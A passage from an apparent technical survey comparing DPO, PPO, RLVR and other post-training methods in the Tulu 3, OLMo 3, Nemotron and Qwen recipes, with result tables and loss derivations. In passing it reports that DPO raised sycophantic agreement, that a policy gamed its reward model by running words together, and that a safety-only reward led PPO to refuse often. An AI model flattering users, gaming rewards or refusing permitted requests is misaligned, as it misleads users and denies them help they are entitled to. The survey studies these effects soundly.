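| SFT checkpoint, no further training | | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8, 52.9 |
| Standard DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5, 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8, 53.4, 55.2, 55.7, 56.1, 57.3 |

Most of these runs made the model worse. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint, but it had six runs, while PPO had two and standard DPO had one. The median length-normalised DPO run scored about 55.5, the same as the better PPO run.

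The number of training epochs mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. With the same learning rate and $\beta$, length-normalised DPO scored 57.3 after one epoch and 53.4 after three. Standard DPO was run only once, also for three epochs, so it may have been overtrained too. These runs were enough to find a good setting for Tulu 3, but they are weak evidence of how the algorithms would rank with equal tuning.

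Later in development, Lambert and colleagues compared DPO and PPO more carefully. They trained a reward model on one of their own preference mixes and ran PPO on the same prompts for 300,000 episodes, each of them one sampled answer. They varied the KL penalty and the learning-rate warm-up, but PPO's average score remained slightly below DPO's. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time.

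DPO and PPO performed almost equally well here using the same preference data, though the result probably understates PPO's performance. Lambert and colleagues trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and they accept that more computation or tuning could raise PPO's score. DPO also had an advantage because the team had been using it to decide which preference data to keep. Data selected because it produces good DPO models may not be the best data for training a reward model.

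A team with limited resources might still choose DPO because it costs less. Since every answer exists before training starts, Lambert and colleagues computed the reference model's log-probabilities once and stored them, so they didn't have to keep the reference model in memory during training. Online training can't save memory in the same way. With this change, DPO on the 70-billion-parameter model took 19 hours on 64 GPUs.

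### Online DPO and rejection sampling did not help

Adding fresh samples to the Tulu 3 DPO recipe did not clearly improve its math scores. Lambert and colleagues tried online DPO, in which a reward model chooses between two new answers from the current policy. They trained the reward model on a public dataset of about 82,000 pairs, then on math pairs that included the policy's own answers. Starting from a Tulu 3 DPO checkpoint, they ran 200,000 episodes on math problems. GSM8K scores rose little or not at all, and MATH scores fell. Changing the sampling temperature and the KL penalty didn't help, and the team did not pursue the method further.

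The reward model is the most likely cause. It estimates whether a solution looks good, so it can reward a fluent wrong answer that a verifier would reject. When Lambert and colleagues used a verifier to train similar DPO checkpoints with PPO, scores on GSM8K and MATH both rose. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO with a mathematics verifier also beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500. But the Tulu 3 experiments changed both the loss and the source of the reward, so they can't confirm this explanation.

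Rejection sampling was also disappointing, with minimal gains for the computation required. The model wrote several new answers to each SFT prompt, and a judge ranked them together with the original answer from the dataset. The best answer became the new SFT example, the others supplied rejected answers for DPO, and the whole pipeline ran again. Lambert and colleagues found that a strong judge was essential and that publicly available models struggled to pick the best candidate. Results were much better when the judge could keep the original answer than when it had to choose a new one.

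That last finding suggests why a technique central to Llama 3 helped Tulu 3 so little. Many of Tulu 3's original answers came from stronger models. GPT-4o wrote the solutions to its new mathematics problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs. A model with 8 billion parameters would rarely produce better answers by sampling. Filtering a model's own answers helps more when no stronger model has already answered the prompts.

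### What verifiable rewards added to Tulu 3

In the final stage, a correct answer received a reward of 10 and a wrong one received 0. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models trained on about 30,000 prompts. Half were math problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and half were instructions with constraints that a program can check. Adding the reward model's scores to the verifier's made the results noisier and lowered GSM8K accuracy.

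| Model and benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 70B, average | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405B, average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| 8B, MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 70B, MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 405B, MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 70B, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| 405B, AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

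DPO accounted for most of the improvement in average score at every model size, but much of its gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length. DPO raised that score by about 20 points at each size. This increase accounts for 43% of DPO's gain for the 8-billion-parameter model, 54% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 89% for the largest. On the other nine benchmarks in the largest model's average, DPO added an average of about a quarter of a point each.

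RLVR's gains were smaller and mostly confined to the skills it trained. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6% and IFEval from 81.1% to 82.4%, but it lowered the safety average from 87.2 to 85.5. It took 65 hours on eight GPUs, while DPO took 10 hours on the same number. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed within a KL divergence of 1 from its starting point, probably because of a low learning rate, so RLVR may have produced no gain there only because it barely changed the model.

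The largest model best shows what the online stage could do. Lambert and colleagues trained it only on MATH, because GSM8K scores were already near their ceiling and the instruction-following data had not helped much in initial runs. Its MATH score rose by more than 5 points in the first 25 steps and was still rising at 75 steps, when the team ran out of computing time. About half of the final 7.4-point gain recovered points the model had lost during DPO.

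The gains also appeared on five tasks that the team had kept out of development. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 29.9 after SFT, 31.9 after DPO and 32.4 after RLVR, and the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0, 44.4 and 44.4. DPO's gains therefore did not come only from choosing data to suit the development benchmarks.

Lambert and colleagues also asked whether RLVR needs DPO before it. On GSM8K, a run from the SFT checkpoint reached the same reward on the training problems as one from a DPO checkpoint, but it moved further from its starting point. Online training could apparently make up for skipping DPO, at least on the training problems. Test scores were usually better when training started from the stronger checkpoint.

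### From Tulu 2 to OLMo 3

Tulu 2, released in 2023, used SFT followed by DPO on answers graded by an AI model, with no online stage. DPO made such models better at chat, but Lambert and colleagues describe them as lagging behind in mathematics and precise instruction following. In their tests of a version of Tulu 2 built on Llama 3.1 8B, DPO raised the DeepMind Mathematics score from 13.6% to 14.5% with one style of prompt and lowered it from 21.7% to 18.6% with another.

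Unlike the Tulu models, the institute's OLMo models start from base models that it pre-trains itself. OLMo 2 follows the Tulu 3 recipe of SFT, DPO and RLVR with permissively licensed data, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what a model has trained on. OLMo 3 keeps the three stages in the same order but changes more within them.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Think, which writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer. The OLMo 3 team used preference training to improve this reasoning, whereas most recent developers of such models had regarded it as a way to match human tastes and skipped it. Following the delta-learning approach of Geng and colleagues, the team paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B.

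The rejected answers were essential. A development checkpoint with 7 billion parameters averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on the Qwen3 32B answers lowered this to 64.5, although Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2. DPO on the same answers, paired with the weak ones as rejected answers, raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned from better examples and so had nothing more to gain from imitation. DPO also increased the share of AIME competition problems that the model solved at least once in several attempts, which suggests that it did more than raise the success rate on problems the model could already solve.

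OLMo 3's online stage uses a modified GRPO. Verifiers score mathematics, code and instruction following, and an AI judge scores chat. The stage drops every prompt whose sampled answers all receive the same reward and samples other prompts to fill the batch.

To test the stages separately, Ettinger and colleagues then ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7-billion-parameter model twice, once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint.

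| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks | LiveCodeBench (coding) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 67.8 | 69.6 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 75.1 | 74.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT and RLVR | 71.9 | 70.7 | 70.0 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 82.3 |

Offline DPO scored 0.8 points higher than online RLVR when both started from the same checkpoint. Few other results favour offline training this directly on hard reasoning tasks. Each score comes from one run, so a difference this small could be noise, and it is safer to treat the two methods as matched.

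DPO also trained on complete reasoning chains from a teacher model that scored 13 points higher than the starting checkpoint. RLVR had no such teacher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

The length of the online run matters too. Ettinger and colleagues extended RLVR for the 32-billion-parameter model from 750 to 2,300 steps, and stopped for lack of computing power while performance was still improving. They had to stop DPO early, by contrast, to get the best results. A tie after 1,000 steps might have become a win for RLVR after 3,000, but long runs take a lot of computing time. The reasoning chains averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the team's original online run for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days. Faster software later cut this to six days.

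The most useful result in the table may be that the gains from DPO and RLVR nearly add up. DPO alone added 2.6 points, RLVR alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0. If both had taught the model the same things, the two together would have added little more than DPO alone.

DPO also made OLMo 3 7B more sycophantic, which these averages don't show. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), sycophantic agreement, the tendency to go along with whatever a user claims, more than doubled after the DPO stage and persisted through RLVR. The DPO data included pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and delta-learning pairs, which have no judge to check what else the preferred answers have in common. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the judged pairs alone.

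### Nemotron: from a reward-aware loss to online RL

NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, released in 2024, went through SFT, then DPO, then three rounds of reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO). NVIDIA designed RPO because the DPO loss keeps pushing the two answers in a pair apart even if the rejected one is nearly as good, which can teach the policy to avoid good answers.

RPO uses a reward model to decide how far apart they should be. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the quantity inside the sigmoid in the standard DPO loss, and let

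$$p = \sigma\big(\eta\,[\,r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

be the strength of the preference according to the reward model, with $\eta$ as a scaling factor. Up to a constant, the RPO loss for one pair is

$$-\,p \log \sigma(\Delta_\theta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$$

With $p = 1$, this is the DPO loss. For any smaller value, the loss is lowest when $\Delta_\theta$ equals the scaled difference in reward. If that difference is 0.4, then $p$ is about 60%, and training stops separating the answers once $\Delta_\theta$ reaches 0.4. IPO also has a target margin, but it is the same for every pair. RPO therefore recovers some of the information that a binary preference discards, without sampling during training.

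NVIDIA later moved most of this work online. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes SFT, then reinforcement learning in many task environments at once, then RLHF. It calls this NVIDIA's first effort to scale up reinforcement learning after pre-training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that the algorithm is GRPO with a correction for differences between the policy that generates answers and the one being trained. The larger *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds a separate stage of reinforcement learning on software engineering. Its outline goes straight from SFT to online training and names no DPO stage.

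*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a related model for text, images, video and audio that still uses DPO, in an offline preference stage before four stages of reinforcement learning. NVIDIA samples candidate answers to visual questions and marks each as correct or incorrect. The loss combines DPO, which compares answers in pairs, with a classifier loss that treats each answer separately as good or bad. Like RFT, this stage filters answers by correctness, but it also learns from the incorrect ones.

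Online training can still improve models that have completed such a recipe. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) further trained a newer NVIDIA model with reinforcement learning on five sets of tasks, one at a time. Scores on twelve headline benchmarks rose by 4.5 to 13.8 points. Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, which built four of those benchmarks. They compared each trained model with the original, not with a DPO version, so the gains don't show that only online training could have improved the model.

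### Qwen: DPO as a step on the way

After SFT, Qwen2 (2024) used DPO in two stages. The offline stage used preference pairs prepared in advance. In the online stage that followed, the current policy generated several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair. Qwen2.5, released later that year, kept offline DPO but replaced online DPO with GRPO.

Qwen3 (2025) dropped the preference stage. Its largest models were trained on long reasoning examples, then with GRPO on verifiable problems, then with more SFT to combine reasoning with direct answers, and finally with general reinforcement learning. The smaller models were trained mainly by distillation from the larger ones. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar sequence for a model that also handles images, with SFT followed by distillation from a strong teacher and then reinforcement learning.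 *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists the technical report for Qwen3.5, a 2026 release, as still forthcoming, so it is unclear whether Qwen3.5 uses DPO again.

Like Meta's return to online training, Alibaba's change of direction is weak evidence against DPO, because the goal changed too. Qwen3 focused more than Qwen2.5 on long reasoning, where a verifier can easily supply reliable rewards.

The table compares the recipes. The last column gives gains in average score for Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, whose reports contain ablations of the preference stage. The OLMo 3 figures are for the finished 7-billion-parameter model on 17 benchmarks.

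| Model | Order of stages | Preference loss | Who wrote the preference pairs | Online stage | Gain by stage, and ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 (2023) | SFT, DPO | DPO | Other models | None | |
| Tulu 3 (2024) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Length-normalised DPO | Mostly other models, some by the SFT model | PPO with a verifier | 8B: DPO +4.1, RLVR +0.4. 70B: +3.6, 0.0. 405B: +2.1, +1.1. Ablation: DPO against PPO |
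| OLMo 2 (2024) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | DPO | A pool of models, with an AI judge | RLVR | |
| OLMo 3 Think (2025) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | DPO | Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | Modified GRPO with verifiers and an AI judge | 7B: DPO +2.2, RLVR +2.8. Ablation: each stage left out |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | SFT, DPO, RPO | DPO, then RPO | NVIDIA's intermediate models | None during a round | |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | SFT, RLVR, software engineering RL, RLHF | None named | | GRPO | |
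| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni (2026) | SFT, preference stage, four RL stages | DPO plus a classifier loss | Sampled answers, marked for correctness | Four RL stages | |
| Qwen2 (2024) | SFT, offline DPO, online DPO | DPO | Prepared pairs, then the current policy | Online DPO with a reward model | |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | SFT, offline DPO, GRPO | DPO | Mainly the SFT model | GRPO with a reward model | |
| Qwen3 (2025), largest models | SFT, reasoning RL, SFT, general RL | None | | GRPO | |

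### How DPO and online RL divide the work

Tulu 3 suggests that DPO improves chat, while online training improves skills that a program can check. Its experiments with preference data partly support this. When Lambert and colleagues added pairs aimed at mathematics and at coding to the DPO data, neither set improved the skill it targeted, but pairs aimed at instruction following did raise IFEval scores.

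OLMo 3 doesn't fit that pattern, because DPO and online RL improved different skills that a program can check. In the finished 7-billion-parameter Think model, DPO raised LiveCodeBench by 7.3 points and AIME 2024 by 5.0, while the online stage raised LiveCodeBench by 0.1 and lowered AIME 2024 by 3.0. DPO lowered IFEval, which tests instruction following, by 2.0 points, and the online stage raised it by 12.3. Qwen2.5 reverses Tulu 3's arrangement. Alibaba used offline DPO for reasoning and instruction following, which a reward model can't score reliably, and online GRPO for qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness.

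The division seems to depend more on the available data and rewards than on the algorithms. OLMo 3's preference pairs contrasted strong reasoning with weak reasoning, and DPO improved the model's reasoning. OLMo 3 also had verifiers that checked constraints exactly, and online training improved the model's ability to meet those constraints. A developer with a good teacher for one skill and a good verifier for another has reason to use both methods.

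The usual order, with DPO before online training, also has a practical basis, since DPO takes little compute and in both Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 it gave online training a better starting point than SFT alone. Some models reverse the order. Llama 4 went through reinforcement learning before DPO, as did Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model whose checkpoints *Represented but misread* (2026) examines. Putting DPO last risks undoing some of the gains from online training, since DPO can lower scores on particular skills, as it did for the largest Tulu 3 model on MATH. Finding out which order is better would require running both from the same SFT checkpoint, with the same preference pairs and verifier.

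## How far weak PPO baselines explain the parity

DPO and PPO performed almost equally well in the development of Tulu 3, but the team had trained PPO's reward model only once, without tuning it. Many of the ties reported since 2023 are open to similar doubts. PPO has more settings than DPO or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and researchers who propose a simpler method have little reason to spend weeks improving their PPO baseline. Some ties may therefore reflect only the difficulty of running PPO well.

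If a simple method matched PPO only because PPO was poorly tuned, then tuning PPO better on the same task should make it outperform the simple method. Testing this also requires PPO's results from before the improvement, because better tuning can't explain a lead that PPO already had.

### The PPO baselines behind the early claims

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, made one of the earliest claims that an offline method could rival PPO. An SFT model writes eight summaries of each Reddit post, a ranking model or reward model sorts them into preferred and rejected ones, and the policy trains on the pairs with the loss

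$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid x)$$

The first term falls to zero once the log-probability of the preferred summary exceeds that of the rejected one by the margin $\delta$. The second term is the SFT loss on either a human summary or the best sampled one, and it keeps the policy near its starting point.

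Zhao and colleagues did not train a PPO model, because they considered PPO difficult to implement and tune correctly. Instead, they asked crowdworkers to compare summaries from their method, SLiC-HF, with summaries OpenAI had released from a 6-billion-parameter PPO model. The crowdworkers preferred SLiC-HF by 66% to 34% when the ranking model had chosen the training pairs, and by 56% to 44% when the reward model had. Only the larger difference was statistically significant. The SFT model behind SLiC-HF had also beaten OpenAI's SFT model by 56% to 44%, so the reward-model version's margin over PPO was no larger than the margin between the two SFT models.

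Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this result. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI had searched for good settings separately for SFT, the reward model and PPO. But the two sides used different base models and scoring models as well as different losses, which weakens the comparison. SLiC-HF's summaries were also four or five words longer on average, and when Zhao and colleagues controlled for length, the two methods did about equally well.

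The original DPO experiments show clearer signs of a weak PPO. In one, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Some PPO runs received the classifier's scores directly, while DPO saw only pairs that the classifier had labelled. DPO still earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. The optimal policy for the RLHF objective earns the highest reward possible at its level of KL divergence, so DPO's higher reward proves that PPO had not reached the optimum. One of the two PPO versions with access to the true reward came straight from a software library, but the other had normalised rewards and further tuning.

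Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned DPO's $\beta$ on Reddit summaries, where DPO led PPO by 4 points. In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time when asked to consider conciseness and 47% when not, so which method won depended on the prompt's wording. On news articles, which neither model had trained on for this task, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's beat them 26% of the time.

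The dialogue comparison did not include a working PPO model. Rafailov and colleagues downloaded one from a well-known source but found no prompt or temperature that made it outperform an untuned base model. They used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO matched or beat best-of-128. That substitute may be harder to beat than PPO, since Amini and colleagues later found that best-of-100 outperformed PPO on summaries, but the experiment didn't test how a good PPO model would have done on dialogue.

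### What can go wrong in a PPO run

Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's summarisation work with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, training each size with four random seeds and using one learning rate throughout. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human ones nearly 80% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues' PPO model, built on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, reached 57% on the same dataset. The judges and prompts differed, so the size of the gap means little, but PPO could probably have done much better than 57%.

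Their paper describes more than 20 implementation details, many of which do not appear in the equations for PPO. For example:

- The reward model learns to score only the token that ends a summary. A summary without this token has no meaningful score, so PPO gives it a fixed reward of -1.
- Programmers often use the same token to end an answer and to pad short answers to a common length. SFT then ignores both uses, and the model may never learn to stop.
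- Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, changes token probabilities between sampling and updating. PPO's probability ratio then differs from 1 even before the policy has changed.

A poor PPO result can come from a poor reward model, in which case improving the optimiser alone could make the result worse. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and earned a higher total reward than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run words together without spaces. The reward models of this size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger ones.

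Huang and colleagues also trained DPO on the same pairs, in the same order, and measured how well $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ predicted human choices on held-out pairs. This score was less accurate than an ordinary reward model at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. PPO learns from the more accurate reward model, which could give it an advantage unrelated to fresh samples. However, DPO ran with the reward model's learning rate and batch size, which may not suit it.

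### Three changes to PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) directly tested the prediction about tuning. They started with a PPO implementation based on public software and made three changes.

**Advantage normalisation** subtracts the batch average from each advantage and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. This makes the size of an update depend less on the scale of the rewards or on errors the value model makes across the whole batch.

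**A larger batch** means 512 answers per update instead of 64. If the policy solves a kind of problem 1% of the time, 64 answers to such problems have a 53% chance of including no correct solution, while 512 have less than a 1% chance. A small batch can leave PPO with only incorrect answers to learn from.

A moving-average reference model slowly follows the policy, as the anchor in J-BOND does, so the KL penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it eventually moves from the SFT model.

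The table shows the effect of adding the changes one after another. The dialogue task used Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a reward model not used in training scored the responses. The programming tasks used Code Llama 34B. The APPS columns give the percentage of problems solved by at least one of five programs, and the CodeContest column gives the percentage solved within 1,000 attempts.

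| Method | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| With a large batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| With a moving-average reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

On introductory problems, the baseline PPO lost more than half of the SFT model's ability. Advantage normalisation recovered nearly all of that loss, and the other two changes raised PPO above the SFT model. How much each change contributed depends on the order in which Xu and colleagues added them, so the table doesn't show how much the larger batch would have helped on its own.

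On dialogue, tuning made little difference. DPO scored 0.611 and the baseline PPO scored 0.706, and all three changes together raised PPO only to 0.718. The baseline was already a reasonably complete implementation, with value clipping and other common PPO techniques. A lack of refinements like these three changes therefore can't explain why an earlier PPO model would only tie with DPO on dialogue. A more basic fault, such as an unsuitable learning rate or a bad reward model, might explain it.

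### Dialogue and safety

Xu and colleagues also tested iterative DPO, using a reward model to label each round's new answers. This method reached a dialogue reward of 0.678, more than halfway from offline DPO's reward to tuned PPO's.

The difference was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge. On 100 prompts, it chose PPO over offline DPO 42 times and the reverse 30 times, with 28 ties. If the methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36 to 28. Human judges also preferred PPO, by 45% to 29% over offline DPO and by 38% to 33% over iterative DPO. Tuned PPO is probably better than offline DPO here, but these judgements don't rule out parity with iterative DPO.

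The safety experiments used SafeRLHF, a dataset whose answer pairs have separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful answer when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. Separate models scored the results, with helpfulness measured relative to a released model called Beaver. All the runs below started from Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

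| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | -2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | -4.19 | 55.4% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers, then DPO | -1.62 | 71.8% |
| SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers, then PPO | 4.47 | 99.6% |
| Four rounds of iterative DPO | -2.96 | 99.9% |

PPO is far ahead of offline DPO here, and iterative DPO matches PPO's safety but not its helpfulness. DPO's results also depend heavily on which pairs it is trained on. When Xu and colleagues removed pairs with two unsafe answers, DPO's helpfulness rose to 2.46 and its safety rate to 80.8%. Removing pairs with two safe answers as well raised the safety rate to 95.8% but cut helpfulness to -2.86. Their main comparison used this last version of DPO against PPO trained on unfiltered data, which makes DPO look less helpful than it could be.

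With both filters, PPO's helpfulness fell to -8.04, and 94.9% of its answers were safe. Its reward model, trained on the remaining pairs, scored answers only on safety, and the policy often refused to answer. DPO therefore did better than PPO on both measures on that dataset, although the two seem to have started from different SFT models.

### Code

On APPS, PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. Iterative DPO used the same tests to label the policy's programs, and took a correct program from the dataset if the policy hadn't written one. The table gives the percentage of introductory problems solved within five attempts.

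| Code Llama model | SFT | Iterative DPO | Tuned PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

The results for the 34-billion-parameter model match the prediction. Baseline PPO scored 18.0%, about 16 points below iterative DPO, while tuned PPO finished 10 points above iterative DPO. A researcher who tested only the baseline would have concluded that DPO was much better. But tuning didn't make PPO useful at every size, since the 7-billion-parameter model ended slightly below SFT.

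CodeContest is harder. The model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, the public tests in the problem statement narrow these to ten, and the problem counts as solved if any of the ten passes the hidden tests. On the test set, the SFT model solved 15.2% of problems, PPO 22.4% and iterative DPO 3.2%. Offline DPO solved none, and its model had begun to write meaningless code.

### Why DPO can favour answers it never saw

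Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's difficulties to answers outside the preference data. Their example has three possible answers. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and gives $y_3$ a probability of zero. The dataset contains a single pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. If the policy gives these two answers the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

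Any policy with $b = 0$ and $a > 0$ minimises this loss. These include the ideal policy, with $a = 1$, but also one that gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.1 and $y_3$ a probability of 0.9. PPO can't learn the second policy, because any probability on $y_3$ would make the KL penalty infinite.

How much of this depends on the zero? The loss ignores $y_3$ whatever its reference probability, so that part of the example survives. PPO's protection does not. In the conference slides, Xu and colleagues suppose that the reward model gives the three answers scores of 1, 0 and 10, making a large error on the one it has never seen. If the reference model gives $y_3$ a small positive probability, the optimum of the RLHF objective satisfies

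$$\frac{\pi^*(y_3)}{\pi^*(y_1)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_3)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{10-1}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose this probability is one in a million. The optimal policy gives $y_3$ a probability of about 1% with $\beta = 1$ but more than 99% with $\beta = 0.5$, so at the lower value PPO's objective also favours the bad answer. In practice, PPO might still avoid it by never sampling it, since 100,000 samples from the reference model would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

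The zero probability also matters for the general theorem that this example supports. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach by fitting a reward model also minimises the DPO loss, and that PPO cannot reach some DPO solutions. The second part fails if the reference model gives every answer a positive probability, as language models do and as Rafailov and colleagues assume. Any DPO solution $\pi$ that also gives every answer a positive probability then corresponds to the reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which fits the preference data equally well, and PPO with that reward would recover $\pi$. The methods would differ only in which of the many equally good fits they tend to find.

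Training may also never reach a bad solution, even if one exists. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. DPO training from the reference model would then raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged. The probability of $y_3$ would fall, and the policy would approach the ideal one.

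Real networks don't adjust each answer separately. In an experiment with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one answer absent from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. Huang and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected summaries both generally fell during DPO, relative to the reference model. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and we can't tell from a fixed dataset whether those are good. So the example describes a real risk, but it doesn't prove that PPO avoids it.

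### PPO may be the wrong standard

A simple method could match a well-tuned PPO and still do worse than the best online method. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that PPO is needlessly complicated for language models. They trained Llama and Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogues and Reddit summaries, and plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 points in win rate on every combination of model and dataset.

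They also tested RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out. The policy writes $k$ answers to a prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, RLOO's advantages are 2/3, 2/3, -2/3 and -2/3. Each equals the reward minus the group average, multiplied by $k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of responses in the group, so RLOO is close to GRPO without clipping or division by the standard deviation. RLOO outperformed PPO, DPO and RAFT on every model and dataset tested.

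RAFT's loss to RLOO is informative because both methods draw fresh answers and use the same reward model. RAFT trains only on the best of the $k$ answers, while RLOO also learns from the others. Ahmadian and colleagues also found RLOO less sensitive than RAFT to noise and to the strength of the KL penalty. On these tasks, then, discarding the other answers hurt performance, which a comparison with PPO alone might not have shown.

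They trace PPO's problems partly to its value model. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how far PPO relies on the value model's predictions instead of the final reward. In their tests on Llama, reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, which uses the full reward and keeps the value model only as a baseline, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. Clipping made little difference, since it affected less than 5% of the loss on average. They argue that the SFT model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so updates are less noisy than in the video games and robotics tasks for which researchers designed PPO's safeguards. Xu and colleagues' tuned PPO also used $\lambda = 1$, while Huang and colleagues' used 0.95.

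A 20-point lead for such a simple algorithm also suggests that at least one PPO run was poor. If so, even researchers studying PPO's components closely had trouble producing a consistently strong baseline.

### Weak offline baselines

Offline baselines can be neglected too. The DPO model that solved no CodeContest problems started from an SFT model that solved 15.2%, so DPO training had broken it. Xu and colleagues used a fixed learning rate, varied the batch size, and tested $\beta$ on other tasks. They took their preference pairs from the dataset instead of sampling them from the policy, and their loss lacked a likelihood term like the one Meta added in Llama 3 to keep the probability of preferred answers from falling. They treated the baseline PPO's collapse on APPS as a problem to fix, and DPO's collapse on CodeContest may have been fixable too.

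The choice of starting model alone can make DPO look much worse than PPO. On APPS with Code Llama 13B, DPO solved 0.24% of problems when it started from the pre-trained model and 12.8% when it started from the SFT model. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively. PPO's lead was thus more than 13 points from the pre-trained model, but only about 2 in the fairer comparison from the SFT model. The conference slides accordingly recommend an extra round of SFT on the preferred answers before DPO, followed by repeated rounds of generating and labeling new answers.

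On dialogue, changing $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2 moved DPO's reward only between 0.597 and 0.611, so a better $\beta$ in that range would not have closed the gap with PPO. Tang et al. and Chaudhry both tuned the offline method more than the online one, and online training still performed better. Undertuned offline baselines can exaggerate the advantage of online training, but they don't account for all of it.

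Tuning PPO does not always produce a large gap either. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO by less than a point on average, and in Tulu 3, PPO was still slightly behind after some tuning.

### Which ties the argument removes

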